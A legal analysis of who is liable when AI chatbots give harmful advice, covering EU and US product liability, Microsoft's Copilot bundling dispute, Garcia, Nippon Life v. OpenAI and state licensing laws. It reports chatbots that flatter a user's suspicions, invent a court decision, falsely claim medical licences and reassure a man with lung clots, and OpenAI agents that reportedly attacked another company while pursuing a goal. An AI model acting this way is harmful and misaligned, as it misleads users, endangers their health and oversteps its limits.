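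The ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. They had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. Microsoft showed them this plan only after they had started to cancel. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), Microsoft hid the plan deliberately, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of Copilot. The ACCC does not claim that the price increase itself was illegal.

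Shortly after the ACCC sued, Microsoft told subscribers that it regretted not being clearer and offered refunds to those who switched, as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports. It is still fighting the case. In its defence, Microsoft admits that the messages did not mention the Classic plan but calls the plan a limited offer to retain departing customers, according to the law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026). Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with this argument. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million.

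A Personal subscriber who refused Copilot paid A$50 less on the Classic plan. That difference, 31% of the new price, is a rough price for the assistant, even though the bill did not list it separately. Classic subscribers also kept the other improvements Microsoft had made over the past decade without paying the increase. This weakens the objection Microsoft can make, that the increase also paid for those improvements because it was the first since about 2014, apart from currency adjustments.

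Microsoft's defence could help an injured user. Microsoft argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, and that Copilot was part of that. A company that takes this position would struggle to argue that the assistant in case B was a gift to the patient. Under this argument, the unchanged price in case B makes no difference, because the monthly fee pays for whatever the subscription includes that month.

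The lawsuit will not settle who is liable for a wrong answer. The ACCC measures a subscriber's loss as the price difference between the two plans, so a Personal subscriber who would have switched to the cheaper one lost A$50 a year, whether or not Copilot gave bad advice.

Regulators in Europe are investigating similar complaints. The Italian Competition Authority is examining whether Microsoft made it clear enough that it had added AI services to the subscription. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case on 27 July 2026. It has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026).

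A visible price increase would be a poor test of whether users pay for an assistant. In Britain, Microsoft's existing subscribers received Copilot from January 2025 at no extra cost until their next renewal, when Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan by default, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. Under that test, a subscriber who received a dangerous answer the day before renewal would have fewer rights than one who received it the day after.

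### The beauty parlour and the dentist

American courts dealt with a similar argument about hidden prices long before software subscriptions. In 1963 a beautician at a New Jersey parlour recommended a permanent wave to a regular customer, Mrs Newmark, and applied a lotion. Her forehead blistered and much of her hair fell out, and her doctor blamed the lotion. The jury found that the parlour had not been negligent, so she could win only if it was liable without fault. The parlour argued that it had provided a service and had not charged separately for the lotion.

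The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this reply in *Newmark v. Gimbel's Inc.* (1969). Justice Francis called the transaction a hybrid of a sale and a service. He reasoned that a parlour obviously considers the cost of the lotion when it sets the price of a wave, so the argument that it made no separate charge for the lotion "puts excessive emphasis on form". The New Jersey Courts list the decision with others that extended strict liability beyond purchased goods, such as to leased vehicles.

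The patient in case B could say the same about the assistant and the monthly fee. The comparison is imperfect, because a spreadsheet works without an assistant, whereas a permanent wave needs lotion. Nobody doubted that the lotion was a product, so *Newmark* helps the patient on the question of price but not in rebutting the argument that a chatbot's answer is mere information.

The parlour also pointed out that New Jersey courts had refused to hold a dentist strictly liable when a defective needle broke in a patient's jaw. Francis answered that patients pay a dentist for professional skill, while a beautician runs a commercial enterprise. A software company looks much more like the beautician. To get the dentist's exemption, it would have to argue that it sells professional judgement, and might then have to meet a professional's standard of care.

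*Newmark* is binding only in New Jersey, but section 20 of the Third Restatement takes a similar approach. It covers a combination of products and services if either the whole transaction or the product part alone would be covered. For warranties, many courts ask instead what the contract was mainly for. That test favours the user in case B, who subscribed mainly to get software, but only if the court treats online software as goods.

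### Components and control under the EU directive

In the European Union, the maker of a finished product is liable for defects in its components. Article 4(4) of the Product Liability Directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product or interconnected with it. The definition includes a "related service", which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system.

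The software company in case B might deny that its assistant is a related service, because the spreadsheet can calculate without it. If drafting text on request is one of the programs' advertised functions, the user could answer that they can't do this without the assistant. The dispute probably doesn't matter, because the assistant is software and can be a component even if it isn't a related service.

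A manufacturer is liable only for components within its control. Under Article 4(5), these include components it integrates or supplies itself and those it authorises someone else to add. According to recital 18, a manufacturer also has control if it presents another firm's service as part of its own product, but not if it merely makes a connection technically possible or recommends a brand. A phone maker that advertises a built-in chatbot could therefore be liable for it even if another company runs it, but would not be liable for one the owner downloaded later. In case B, the company itself switched on the assistant, so it had control.

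If the company bought the model, the model developer can also be liable, because Article 8 covers the maker of a defective component that made the finished product defective. Article 12 then lets the patient claim the whole loss from either firm. If the software company pays the $60,000 and a court later finds the developer 70% responsible, the software company can try to recover $42,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the software company bears that loss.

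The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the software company's instructions. The defence might apply if the company had told the model to answer briefly and never to send users to a pharmacist. It would be much weaker if the model made the same mistake without those instructions.

Contract claims are simpler, because the user normally brings them against the firm that made the contract. A British subscriber can rely on the Consumer Rights Act against the software company no matter who trained the model. But it may still be unclear which company within a corporate group is responsible. Maddocks notes that in the Australian case, Microsoft's local subsidiary says it is only a reseller and that its parent wrote the disputed messages.

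### Google's role in Garcia

In the United States, too, the maker of a finished product usually can't escape strict liability by blaming a supplier. The California Supreme Court said so in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), which concerned a car with faulty brakes. In case B, the fact that another firm trained the model would therefore matter mainly when the two companies divided the cost. In Florida, however, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so a patient who could not collect from the developer might lose that part of the compensation.

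The supplier's own liability was an issue in *Garcia*, where Megan Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, the company behind the app. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed her to sue Google as a component manufacturer.

A component maker can be liable in Florida if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that:

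- Google engineers had invented and first built the underlying model before leaving to found Character Technologies
- Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design
- Google had supplied the specialised computing power without which the app could not have existed
- the model's human-like manner, once built into the app, made the app defective.

The court added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. It compared this to an earlier case in which a brand-name drug company did not become a supplier to generic drug makers just because they had copied its label. A company that publishes a research paper should therefore not become liable for every chatbot that uses the paper's methods.

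The allegation about computing power is less convincing, because every hosted chatbot needs computers and a cloud company does not usually design its customers' products. The court relied on it together with the claim that Google had contributed the model technology. This pleading-stage ruling therefore does not show that renting out servers is enough for liability.

Garcia could also proceed with a claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of that wrongdoing. She relied on internal reports in which Google employees had warned about the dangers of LaMDA, the earlier Google model on which she says the app was built. The court accepted that the reports could show knowledge, and that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs instead of offering only what any customer could get. A developer that sells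 a model despite internal warnings about a specific danger might face a similar claim.

The court was stricter about Google's alleged gain from users' data. It rejected an unjust enrichment claim based on Google's access to models that Character Technologies had trained on the data, because that benefit was indirect, but it allowed the claim that Google had direct access to the boy's data. The case settled before anyone had to prove these allegations.

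### The claims against Microsoft over ChatGPT

Swift describes the San Francisco lawsuits over ChatGPT as claims against both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Microsoft is a defendant in some of them. In one, a state-court suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

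Unlike the main theory against Google, this one is based on Microsoft's part in a decision to release a product. Owning shares in OpenAI or selling it computing power on ordinary terms would not normally make Microsoft liable for OpenAI's products. The estate has a much stronger argument if Microsoft could have stopped the release and knew about the missing tests. No court appears to have ruled on this argument yet.

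### When a company builds on the non-profit's model

In case C, the patient runs the non-profit group's model at home. Suppose instead that a company downloads the model, builds it into a free health app and sells advertising in the app. The patient asks the app about the painkiller and gets the same wrong answer.

Under the EU directive, if the model is defective, the company is now liable and the group is not. Recital 15 allows a court to hold a manufacturer liable for defects in free and open-source software that it builds into a product in the course of a commercial activity. The author who supplied the software non-commercially is not liable, so the company probably can't recover any of the $60,000 from the group under the directive either.

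The group's position changes if it starts to act commercially. If the company paid the group to adapt the model for health questions, the adapted version would look like an ordinary commercial component, and the group could be liable together with the company. If a volunteer instead built the same app for fun and showed no advertisements, probably nobody would be liable under the directive, even if the app gave the same answer.

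American strict liability should lead to much the same result. The company distributes the app to promote its advertising business and is responsible for the parts it uses. Section 5 of the Third Restatement makes a component supplier liable only if it is in the business of selling or distributing components, and the group can deny that it is. The group should be careful about relying on *Garcia*, however, because the limit in that ruling concerned similar technology that Google had made public, whereas here the company uses the group's actual weights.

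The table covers cases where the model is defective, the defect caused the patient's injury and the court treats the software as a product.

| Arrangement | Liable under the EU directive | Strictly liable in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Case B, with the software company's own model | The software company | The software company |
| Case B, with a model bought from a commercial developer | Both firms, each for the whole loss | Probably both, but some states divide the loss by fault |
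| Case C, with the model running on the user's own computer | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Case C, with the model in a company's free app that carries advertisements | The company | The company, and probably not the group |
| The same app, after the company pays the group to adapt the model | Probably both | Probably both |

A company that buys a model from a commercial developer can often share the cost of the model's defects with that developer, but one that takes a free model from a charity may have nobody to share it with. The patient can still recover the full loss from the app company if the company has the money.

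## Deciding whether a professional's duties apply to free advice

If the strict liability claim fails, the patient in case A has to prove that the company was careless, and the outcome may depend on how much care the law required. The company is not a pharmacist, but its chatbot answered the kind of question a pharmacist would answer. Comparing the company to a pharmacist could help either side, because professionals are exempt from some kinds of liability but must take more care than other people.

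### The pharmacist's exemption from strict liability

American courts have rarely held professionals strictly liable. In *Gagne v. Bertran* (1954), a soil tester underestimated the depth of loose fill under some building land. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that people who hire such experts "purchase service, not insurance". They can expect reasonable competence, but not a correct result every time.

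In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the same court exempted a pharmacy from strict liability for a drug it had sold. The claimant blamed her cancer on the drug, a synthetic hormone called DES that her mother had taken during pregnancy, and sued both the pharmacy and a manufacturer. The court accepted that a pharmacist both sells goods and performs a service. It gave more weight to the service, partly because state law treated pharmacy as a health profession with its own training and licences. It also feared that pharmacies facing strict liability would stop stocking useful drugs that carried even a remote risk.

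A provider could argue that a chatbot answering questions about drugs performs the pharmacist's service and, unlike the pharmacist, does not sell the drug. But the court in *Murphy* relied on licensing, and the provider has no licence, so it would be claiming the privileges of a profession it is not allowed to practise. The provider also resembles the manufacturer more than the pharmacist, because it designs the system and supplies it to millions of people. The court did not exempt manufacturers, although California later limited drug makers' strict liability for reasons specific to prescription medicines.

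The exemption would suit a company that employed licensed pharmacists to review answers before users saw them. An injured user would then probably have to prove negligence, but the court would ask what a competent pharmacist would have done.

### When free advice creates a duty

The leading English case on careless advice concerned a free answer. In *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* (1963), an advertising agency was placing orders for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them itself if the client failed. Through its own bank, it asked Easipower's bank, Heller, whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000.

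In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords held that a person with special knowledge or skill can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on their advice, even without a contract or a fee. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency that had relied on a bank's credit reference for a client, still lost because the bank, Heller, had written that it gave the reference "without responsibility".

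Lord Devlin considered the lack of a fee most closely. He thought payment is good evidence that the adviser knew the recipient was relying on the advice, so a court has to look harder at the relationship when nobody has paid. But a court should also ask whether the adviser benefits indirectly. He observed that a bank gives references because refusing them would discourage its customers, not out of kindness. A company that offers a free chatbot to attract subscribers and advertisers is in much the same position.

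An adviser can owe this duty even to friends. In *Burgess v Lejonvarn* (2017), an architect had helped friends with a garden project for free, hoping to charge for later design work. The Court of Appeal found no contract but held that she owed a duty of care in the work she actually did. The friends eventually lost because the trial judge found she had not been careless.

In the US case *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award of $649,500 over advice a lawyer had given for free. Joan Togstad had asked him whether she could sue over treatment that left her husband severely paralysed. After a conversation of an hour at most, he said he did not think she had a case. He looked at no medical records and did not mention the two-year time limit, which ran out before she consulted anyone else. The jury found that her case would have succeeded.

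The Second Restatement of Torts has different rules for financial and physical harm. Section 552, on financial loss, applies only to people who supply false information in the course of their business, profession or employment, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. They need not have charged for the information. According to the commentary, supplying information in the course of business is usually enough to show such an interest, but the section does not cover a lawyer who gives a friend an offhand opinion in the street.

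Section 311, on physical harm, has no such condition and covers anyone who carelessly gives false information on which another person reasonably relies. According to the commentary, most cases will involve a business, but the rule may apply even where the speaker gains nothing. The lack of payment then affects only whether the reliance was reasonable, since a sensible person does not trust a casual bystander on a dangerous matter.

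The California Supreme Court relied on section 311 in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). Several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him, and a student at his next school alleged that he had molested her. The court allowed her claim against the districts to proceed, even though nobody had paid for the references and she had not read them.

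Section 323 covers services that a person should recognise as necessary to protect someone else, whether the person acts "gratuitously or for consideration". *Coffee v. McDonnell-Douglas Corp.* (1972) followed similar reasoning. An aircraft company, which was not a medical practice, had examined a pilot before hiring him, and he had not paid for the examination. The company filed an abnormal blood result that no doctor had evaluated, and the pilot turned out to have bone marrow cancer. The California Supreme Court held that the company had no duty to examine him, but that it had to take care once it chose to do so.

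### The painkiller answer and the tax answer

Section 311 does not require a financial interest, so the company in case A could be liable for the painkiller answer even though it shows no advertisements beside health questions. It can show them beside tax questions, where the taxpayer does have to establish that the company had a business or pecuniary interest. Keeping advertisements away from health answers therefore gives a company little protection under these rules.

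The patient's main obstacle under section 311 is *Winter*, in which the publisher of the mushroom guide had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The patient can reply that the chatbot answered one person's question about two named drugs, while a publisher addresses all its readers at once. The company will say it never knew about the question. But under section 311 a person can be careless in how they check information or in how they communicate it, and the company chose how to test the system and how confident its answers should sound.

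A claim under section 323 is harder to make, because a company that lets a general chatbot answer almost any question has not obviously undertaken to protect users from drug interactions. The claim is stronger if the company offers a health feature, connects it to the user's medical records and invites questions about prescriptions.

The taxpayer can probably show that the company had a pecuniary interest, because advertisers and subscribers pay for the service as a whole. But section 552 refers to guidance for others "in their business transactions", and a personal tax return may not be one. Under the section, the supplier is also liable only to the person or limited group it means to guide. A reply to one user's question seems to meet that condition more easily than a newspaper article would.

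Paying for the chatbot would not necessarily help the taxpayer's case. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an early online news service lost money on an investment after reading a report that did not make clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York court dismissed his claim because his relationship with the company was no closer than a newspaper buyer's. The taxpayer would have to show that a chatbot's tailored answer creates a closer relationship than a search for a published article does. That seems plausible, particularly if the taxpayer had typed in income and expenses and the chatbot had used those figures.

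In case B, the monthly fee makes the financial interest easy to prove. In case C, the group's lack of revenue is not a defence under section 311, but the patient would struggle to show that the group gave any information at all, since the user's own computer produced the answer. The taxpayer has the same problem under section 552. (The group's researchers do publish models in the course of their "employment", so a court might accept that part of the test even though the group earns nothing.)

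### Whether an unlicensed company owes a professional's care

When a person who undertakes to provide professional services has a duty of care, section 299A of the Second Restatement sets how much care they owe. They must show the skill that members of the profession normally have, unless they claim to have more or less. The rule depends on what the person undertakes and claims, and its text does not include a fee requirement.

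A defendant without a licence must still meet this standard. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence did not prove carelessness, because having one would not have changed the treatment. But by offering treatment he had held himself out as qualified, so he had to meet the standards of people who treat patients lawfully.

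The English decision in *Philips v William Whiteley Ltd* (1938) is more helpful to providers. A jeweller pierced a customer's ears, and she later developed an abscess. The judge expected the care of a reasonable jeweller, not that of a surgeon, because the customer had gone to a jeweller.

A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI and answers questions on every subject is closer to the jeweller, while one that calls itself a doctor is closer to the chiropractor. Most disputes will fall in between, and how the company markets the chatbot will matter. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. A claimant would certainly quote that, although a court might dismiss it as a boast that nobody takes literally.

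The provider can also argue that it never accepted the user as a patient. Most American courts require a doctor–patient relationship before they hold a doctor liable for malpractice. The Minnesota Supreme Court did not require one in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), where a nurse practitioner had telephoned a hospital doctor about a patient. The doctor allegedly said that the patient did not need to be admitted, and she died a few days later. He had never spoken to her, but the court held that he could owe her a duty because it was foreseeable that others would rely on his opinion. A chatbot provider has more contact with its users than the doctor had with that patient, but no person at the company has exercised medical judgement about any of them.

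The choice of standard could decide the patient's case. If the court holds the provider to the standard of a careful software company, the provider can argue that it tested the chatbot well and that all current models sometimes make mistakes. It will find it much harder to explain why nothing checked the two drugs for a known interaction if the court applies a pharmacist's standard.

### Proposals for AI malpractice and information fiduciaries

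American courts have generally refused to treat programmers as professionals. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company sued because its business computer had not performed as promised, and a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of "computer malpractice". The court said technical complexity alone was no reason to increase the seller's duties.

Bryan Choi, an American law professor, argued in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that malpractice law fits software because experts disagree about how to write safe code. Without an agreed method, a court can ask whether the developer followed a practice that competent developers accept. American courts have traditionally applied this customary-care standard to doctors. Choi's proposal concerns the people who build the system, so a court would compare them with other developers rather than treat the chatbot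 itself as a pharmacist.

In an ordinary negligence case, a court may find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs then had them. Under a customary-care standard, by contrast, a provider would have a much better defence if its rivals also failed to check drug interactions. That standard therefore seems premature for consumer chatbots, whose makers have had only a few years to form customs and have commercial reasons to prefer cheap ones.

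In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi reached a different conclusion for AI than for ordinary software. He favoured strict liability at first, largely because he thought society did not yet depend on AI as it does on other software, so discouraging some of its supply would do less harm. He proposed replacing it later with malpractice where experts continue to disagree, or with ordinary negligence where they settle on common standards. His premise about dependence is weaker now that more than a billion people use AI.

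In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argues that companies that collect personal data and invite people to rely on them should owe duties somewhat like those of a doctor or lawyer, who is a fiduciary and must act loyally in someone else's interests. His theory fits free services well because the relationship depends on data and trust instead of a fee. The extent of the duties would depend on what the company encouraged people to expect, so not every online company would owe the duties of a doctor.

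Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits users' data and attention. A company that earns more when users keep talking cannot easily promise to be loyal to them. Balkin replied in 2020 that a legal duty to users would limit what directors could do for shareholders, just as other laws already do.

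The objection is serious for advertising but matters less to the two injured users, who are complaining about competence. Nobody suggests that the company in case A gave the wrong painkiller answer to please an advertiser. The users would therefore need a fiduciary's duty of care more than the duty of loyalty, which has attracted most of the debate. Congress has not enacted Balkin's proposal.

### Nippon Life and the unlicensed practice of law

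Licensing laws forbid unqualified people to do certain work, whether or not they do it well. A lawsuit in Chicago will test whether this ban applies to the company behind a chatbot.

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against her employer's insurer in January 2024 and gave up the right to pursue it further. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. According to the complaint that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed on 4 March, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion in February 2025.

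Dela Torre then added the insurer to a second lawsuit. The insurer says that Dela Torre filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers in that case, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof, all with ChatGPT's help. One filing cited a 2013 decision that does not exist. When the insurer asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT summarized it.

The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The punitive damages it seeks are about 33 times its costs. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so even if the insurer won completely, it would probably receive less than $3 million in punitive damages.

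OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. The insurer replied that OpenAI is the defendant and must answer for its tool, as Kalish (2026) explains in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

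Kalish thinks OpenAI relies on two conflicting descriptions of ChatGPT, praising it for helping people without lawyers and then describing it as a system that predicts words. The descriptions are compatible, since a calculator is also useful without understanding arithmetic. But they do not rebut the licensing claim, which concerns what the company provides, regardless of what its software understands.

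The insurer also claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and assisted an abuse of the court process. Intention matters more for these claims, and the insurer has quoted OpenAI's account of how its experimental agents attacked another company in July. According to Kalish, OpenAI wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and acted on facts they had inferred. A patient suing for negligence could avoid the dispute over intention, because negligence doesn't require it.

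The insurer relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which forbids anyone to practise law without a licence. Kalish considers a 1917 statute on legal services by corporations the more obvious choice, but the insurer did not use it. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT has free and paid versions but does not say which one Dela Torre used. It probably did not need to, because a person can practise law without charging.

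If OpenAI loses, a legislature might respond as Texas's did in an older dispute. In 1999 a federal court there held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program for preparing legal documents, amounted to the unauthorised practice of law. The Texas legislature quickly changed its statute to exempt software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. Many people now depend on similar help. Kalish reports two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

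The case will reveal little about what OpenAI owes its own users, because the claimant is the insurer, Dela Torre's opponent. A lawyer normally owes the other side no duty of careful advice, and generally cannot be sued for advising a client in good faith to break a contract. The insurer is accusing OpenAI of doing a lawyer's work without a lawyer's legal protections. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled since.

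### Chatbots that pose as doctors

Pennsylvania has a simpler case because it is suing over a chatbot that claimed to have a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free Character.AI account and found a character called Emilie, a "doctor of psychiatry". He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character offered to assess him, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April.

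The state sued Character Technologies on 1 May under its Medical Practice Act, a decades-old law written with human practitioners in mind. The Act allows the state's medical board to seek a court order without showing that anyone was injured. It also covers people who merely purport to practise medicine, so it can apply even though the account was free. The law firm Duane Morris, in *No AI Law, No Problem*, expects licensing laws to apply to AI tools much as they do to people, although no court had ruled on the allegations when it wrote.

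The company's best argument may be that a user created Emilie, as another law firm, Dechert, notes. The state answers that the company runs the system and allowed the character to talk to the public. A provider that wrote such a description itself could not make that argument.

White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that a Spotlight PA reporter tested chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, and that all five gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. The test shows that the safeguards were weak. But on some sites the reporter had to write a description that would produce a doctor, so the test does not show how often an ordinary user would meet a false doctor.

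These laws are harder to apply to a general chatbot that never claims a licence. Scott Winters, a Florida man, is trying to apply them in San Francisco, in a lawsuit over ChatGPT's health advice that *Law360* reported. The newsletter scenarica gives the fullest account of his allegations, though it is unsigned and relies on press reports. Winters had long-standing digestive and prostate conditions and had lost patience with doctors. He says ChatGPT spent a year telling him to rest. On 13 July 2025 he described tenderness in his groin and asked whether to go to hospital, and ChatGPT told him it was probably nothing dangerous. Hours later he called an ambulance, and doctors found large clots in both lungs.

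Winters sued OpenAI and Altman in July 2026 for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. He wants damages and an order pausing ChatGPT Health, a feature that can connect to medical records, until someone independent has evaluated its safety. OpenAI released the feature to all American adults the day after he sued. It responded to the lawsuit that ChatGPT was never meant to replace a healthcare provider and that its terms tell users not to rely on it alone. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a separate lawsuit that also alleges ChatGPT's advice broke California law.

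California bans diagnosing or treating patients without a medical licence, even for free. But the ban is a criminal law that does not expressly let patients sue, so Winters may have to use it as evidence of negligence. He would then have to overcome the reasoning in *Brown v. Shyne*, because a licensed chatbot could have given the same bad advice. His ordinary negligence claim looks stronger because it concerns the advice itself.

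The answer would be different in Texas, which has one of the few licensing rules under which the absence of a fee could decide the case. Its definition of practising medicine covers people who publicly profess to be physicians or who "directly or indirectly" charge money or other compensation. A free chatbot that does not call itself a doctor would fall outside the definition unless advertising revenue or personal data counts as indirect compensation.

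Licensing law helps the taxpayer less. Federal law defines a tax return preparer as someone who prepares returns "for compensation", and California's rules for tax preparers also apply to people who work for a fee or other consideration. Answering a question may not count as preparing a return anyway. Anyone may give a friend free tax advice, and licensing boards are unlikely to object if the advice is bad.

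### State laws on therapy and licensed advice

Several states have written new rules for chatbots. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, lets the state's health licensing boards act against companies whose AI systems use titles or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence. It also bars AI systems from suggesting that a licensed human is providing their advice. The law would clearly cover Emilie, but not the chatbot in case A, which never presented itself as a pharmacist, however dangerous its answer about the painkiller.

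Illinois went further in August 2025 by forbidding companies to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. A Nevada law from the same summer forbids AI providers to claim that their systems can provide professional mental healthcare, or to offer systems that they have specifically programmed to provide it. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had also banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

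A general chatbot can discuss a user's sadness without clearly breaking the Nevada or Illinois law, but it is hard to say when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. Nevada's law refers to specific programming, which favours the maker of a general chatbot, while the Illinois definition depends more on what the service does for the user.

New York legislators have considered a broader rule. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. As introduced, Senate Bill 7263 would also forbid a chatbot to give any substantive response that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not remove liability. If both houses do not pass the bill by the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

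The bill's private right to sue would matter most to the patient, because the other laws mainly give powers to officials. But it could be difficult to apply, because New York does not prosecute everyone who tells a friend that two medicines are safe together. A court would have to decide when a chatbot's answer goes beyond general information and becomes the practice of pharmacy or medicine.

| Law | What it restricts | Does a fee matter? | Who may act |
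|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Attorney Act | Practising law without a licence | No | Courts can punish violations; Nippon Life is testing a claim by an injured opponent |
| Pennsylvania Medical Practice Act | Practising medicine, or purporting to, without a licence | No | The medical board or a state commissioner can seek an injunction |
| Texas definition of practising medicine | Diagnosis or treatment by an unlicensed person | Yes, unless the person publicly professes to be a physician | Mainly state officials |
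| California AB 489 | AI that falsely implies a healthcare licence | No | State licensing boards |
| Illinois therapy law | AI therapy that no licensed professional conducts | No | The state's professional regulator, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada therapy law | AI programmed or marketed to provide professional mental healthcare | No | State officials, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation |
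| New York Senate Bill 7263, as introduced | Substantive advice that would be a crime from an unlicensed person | No | Users who suffer damage |

PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are already applying existing licensing laws to AI, along with older privacy and advertising rules.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

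A company that wants its AI to do a doctor's work usually cannot apply for a medical licence, because states license people. In Utah, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can instead sign an agreement that relaxes particular rules for a limited time, provided the company accepts certain conditions.

Under the first such prescribing agreement, which the state announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. It cannot start a patient on a new drug or renew drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work alone. Doctronic charged about $4 for a renewal and took out malpractice insurance to cover the AI.

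In spring 2026 Utah also approved a pilot with Legion Health for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions, not just renewals, for acne, but only for a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

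These companies can hardly argue that they only publish information. They have agreed to do a prescriber's work, so a court would have good reason to expect a prescriber's care, whatever the patient paid. A company that kept to the limits and the review schedule could also use the records as evidence that it was careful. The patient in case A has no such agreement to rely on, and no record of a doctor's review.

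The agreements cover only the tasks they list. Utah supervises prescription renewals under Doctronic's pilot, but the pilot does not cover the company's free chatbot for medical questions. If a user in Utah asks the chatbot what to take with a prescribed painkiller, the state does not supervise the answer.

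## Checking what ordinary negligence, contract terms and legal shields leave

The patient in case A could sue for ordinary negligence, and might win, even if a court decided that the patient bought nothing, that the chatbot is not a product and that the company never took on a pharmacist's duties. Ordinary negligence requires neither a sale nor a product. The company would then probably look for a defence in its terms of use or in American laws that protect speech.

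### Whether releasing a chatbot creates a duty of care

In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law normally makes one person responsible for another's suicide only if they had something like custody of that person, as when a hospital confines a patient. Megan Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had custody of her son. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that she cited no authority for this.

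The court found a duty on a broader ground. In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes a duty of care if they can control that risk. Payment is not part of this test. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous. The court held that by releasing it to the public they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, so they had to reduce the risk or take precautions against it.

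The rule comes from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). An electricity company had marked where it was safe to dig, and a worker was injured when his trenching machine hit a buried cable in an area marked safe. The Florida Supreme Court held that the company owed him a duty. These facts resemble the painkiller case more than Garcia's because the company, like the chatbot, had told someone that a dangerous thing was safe.

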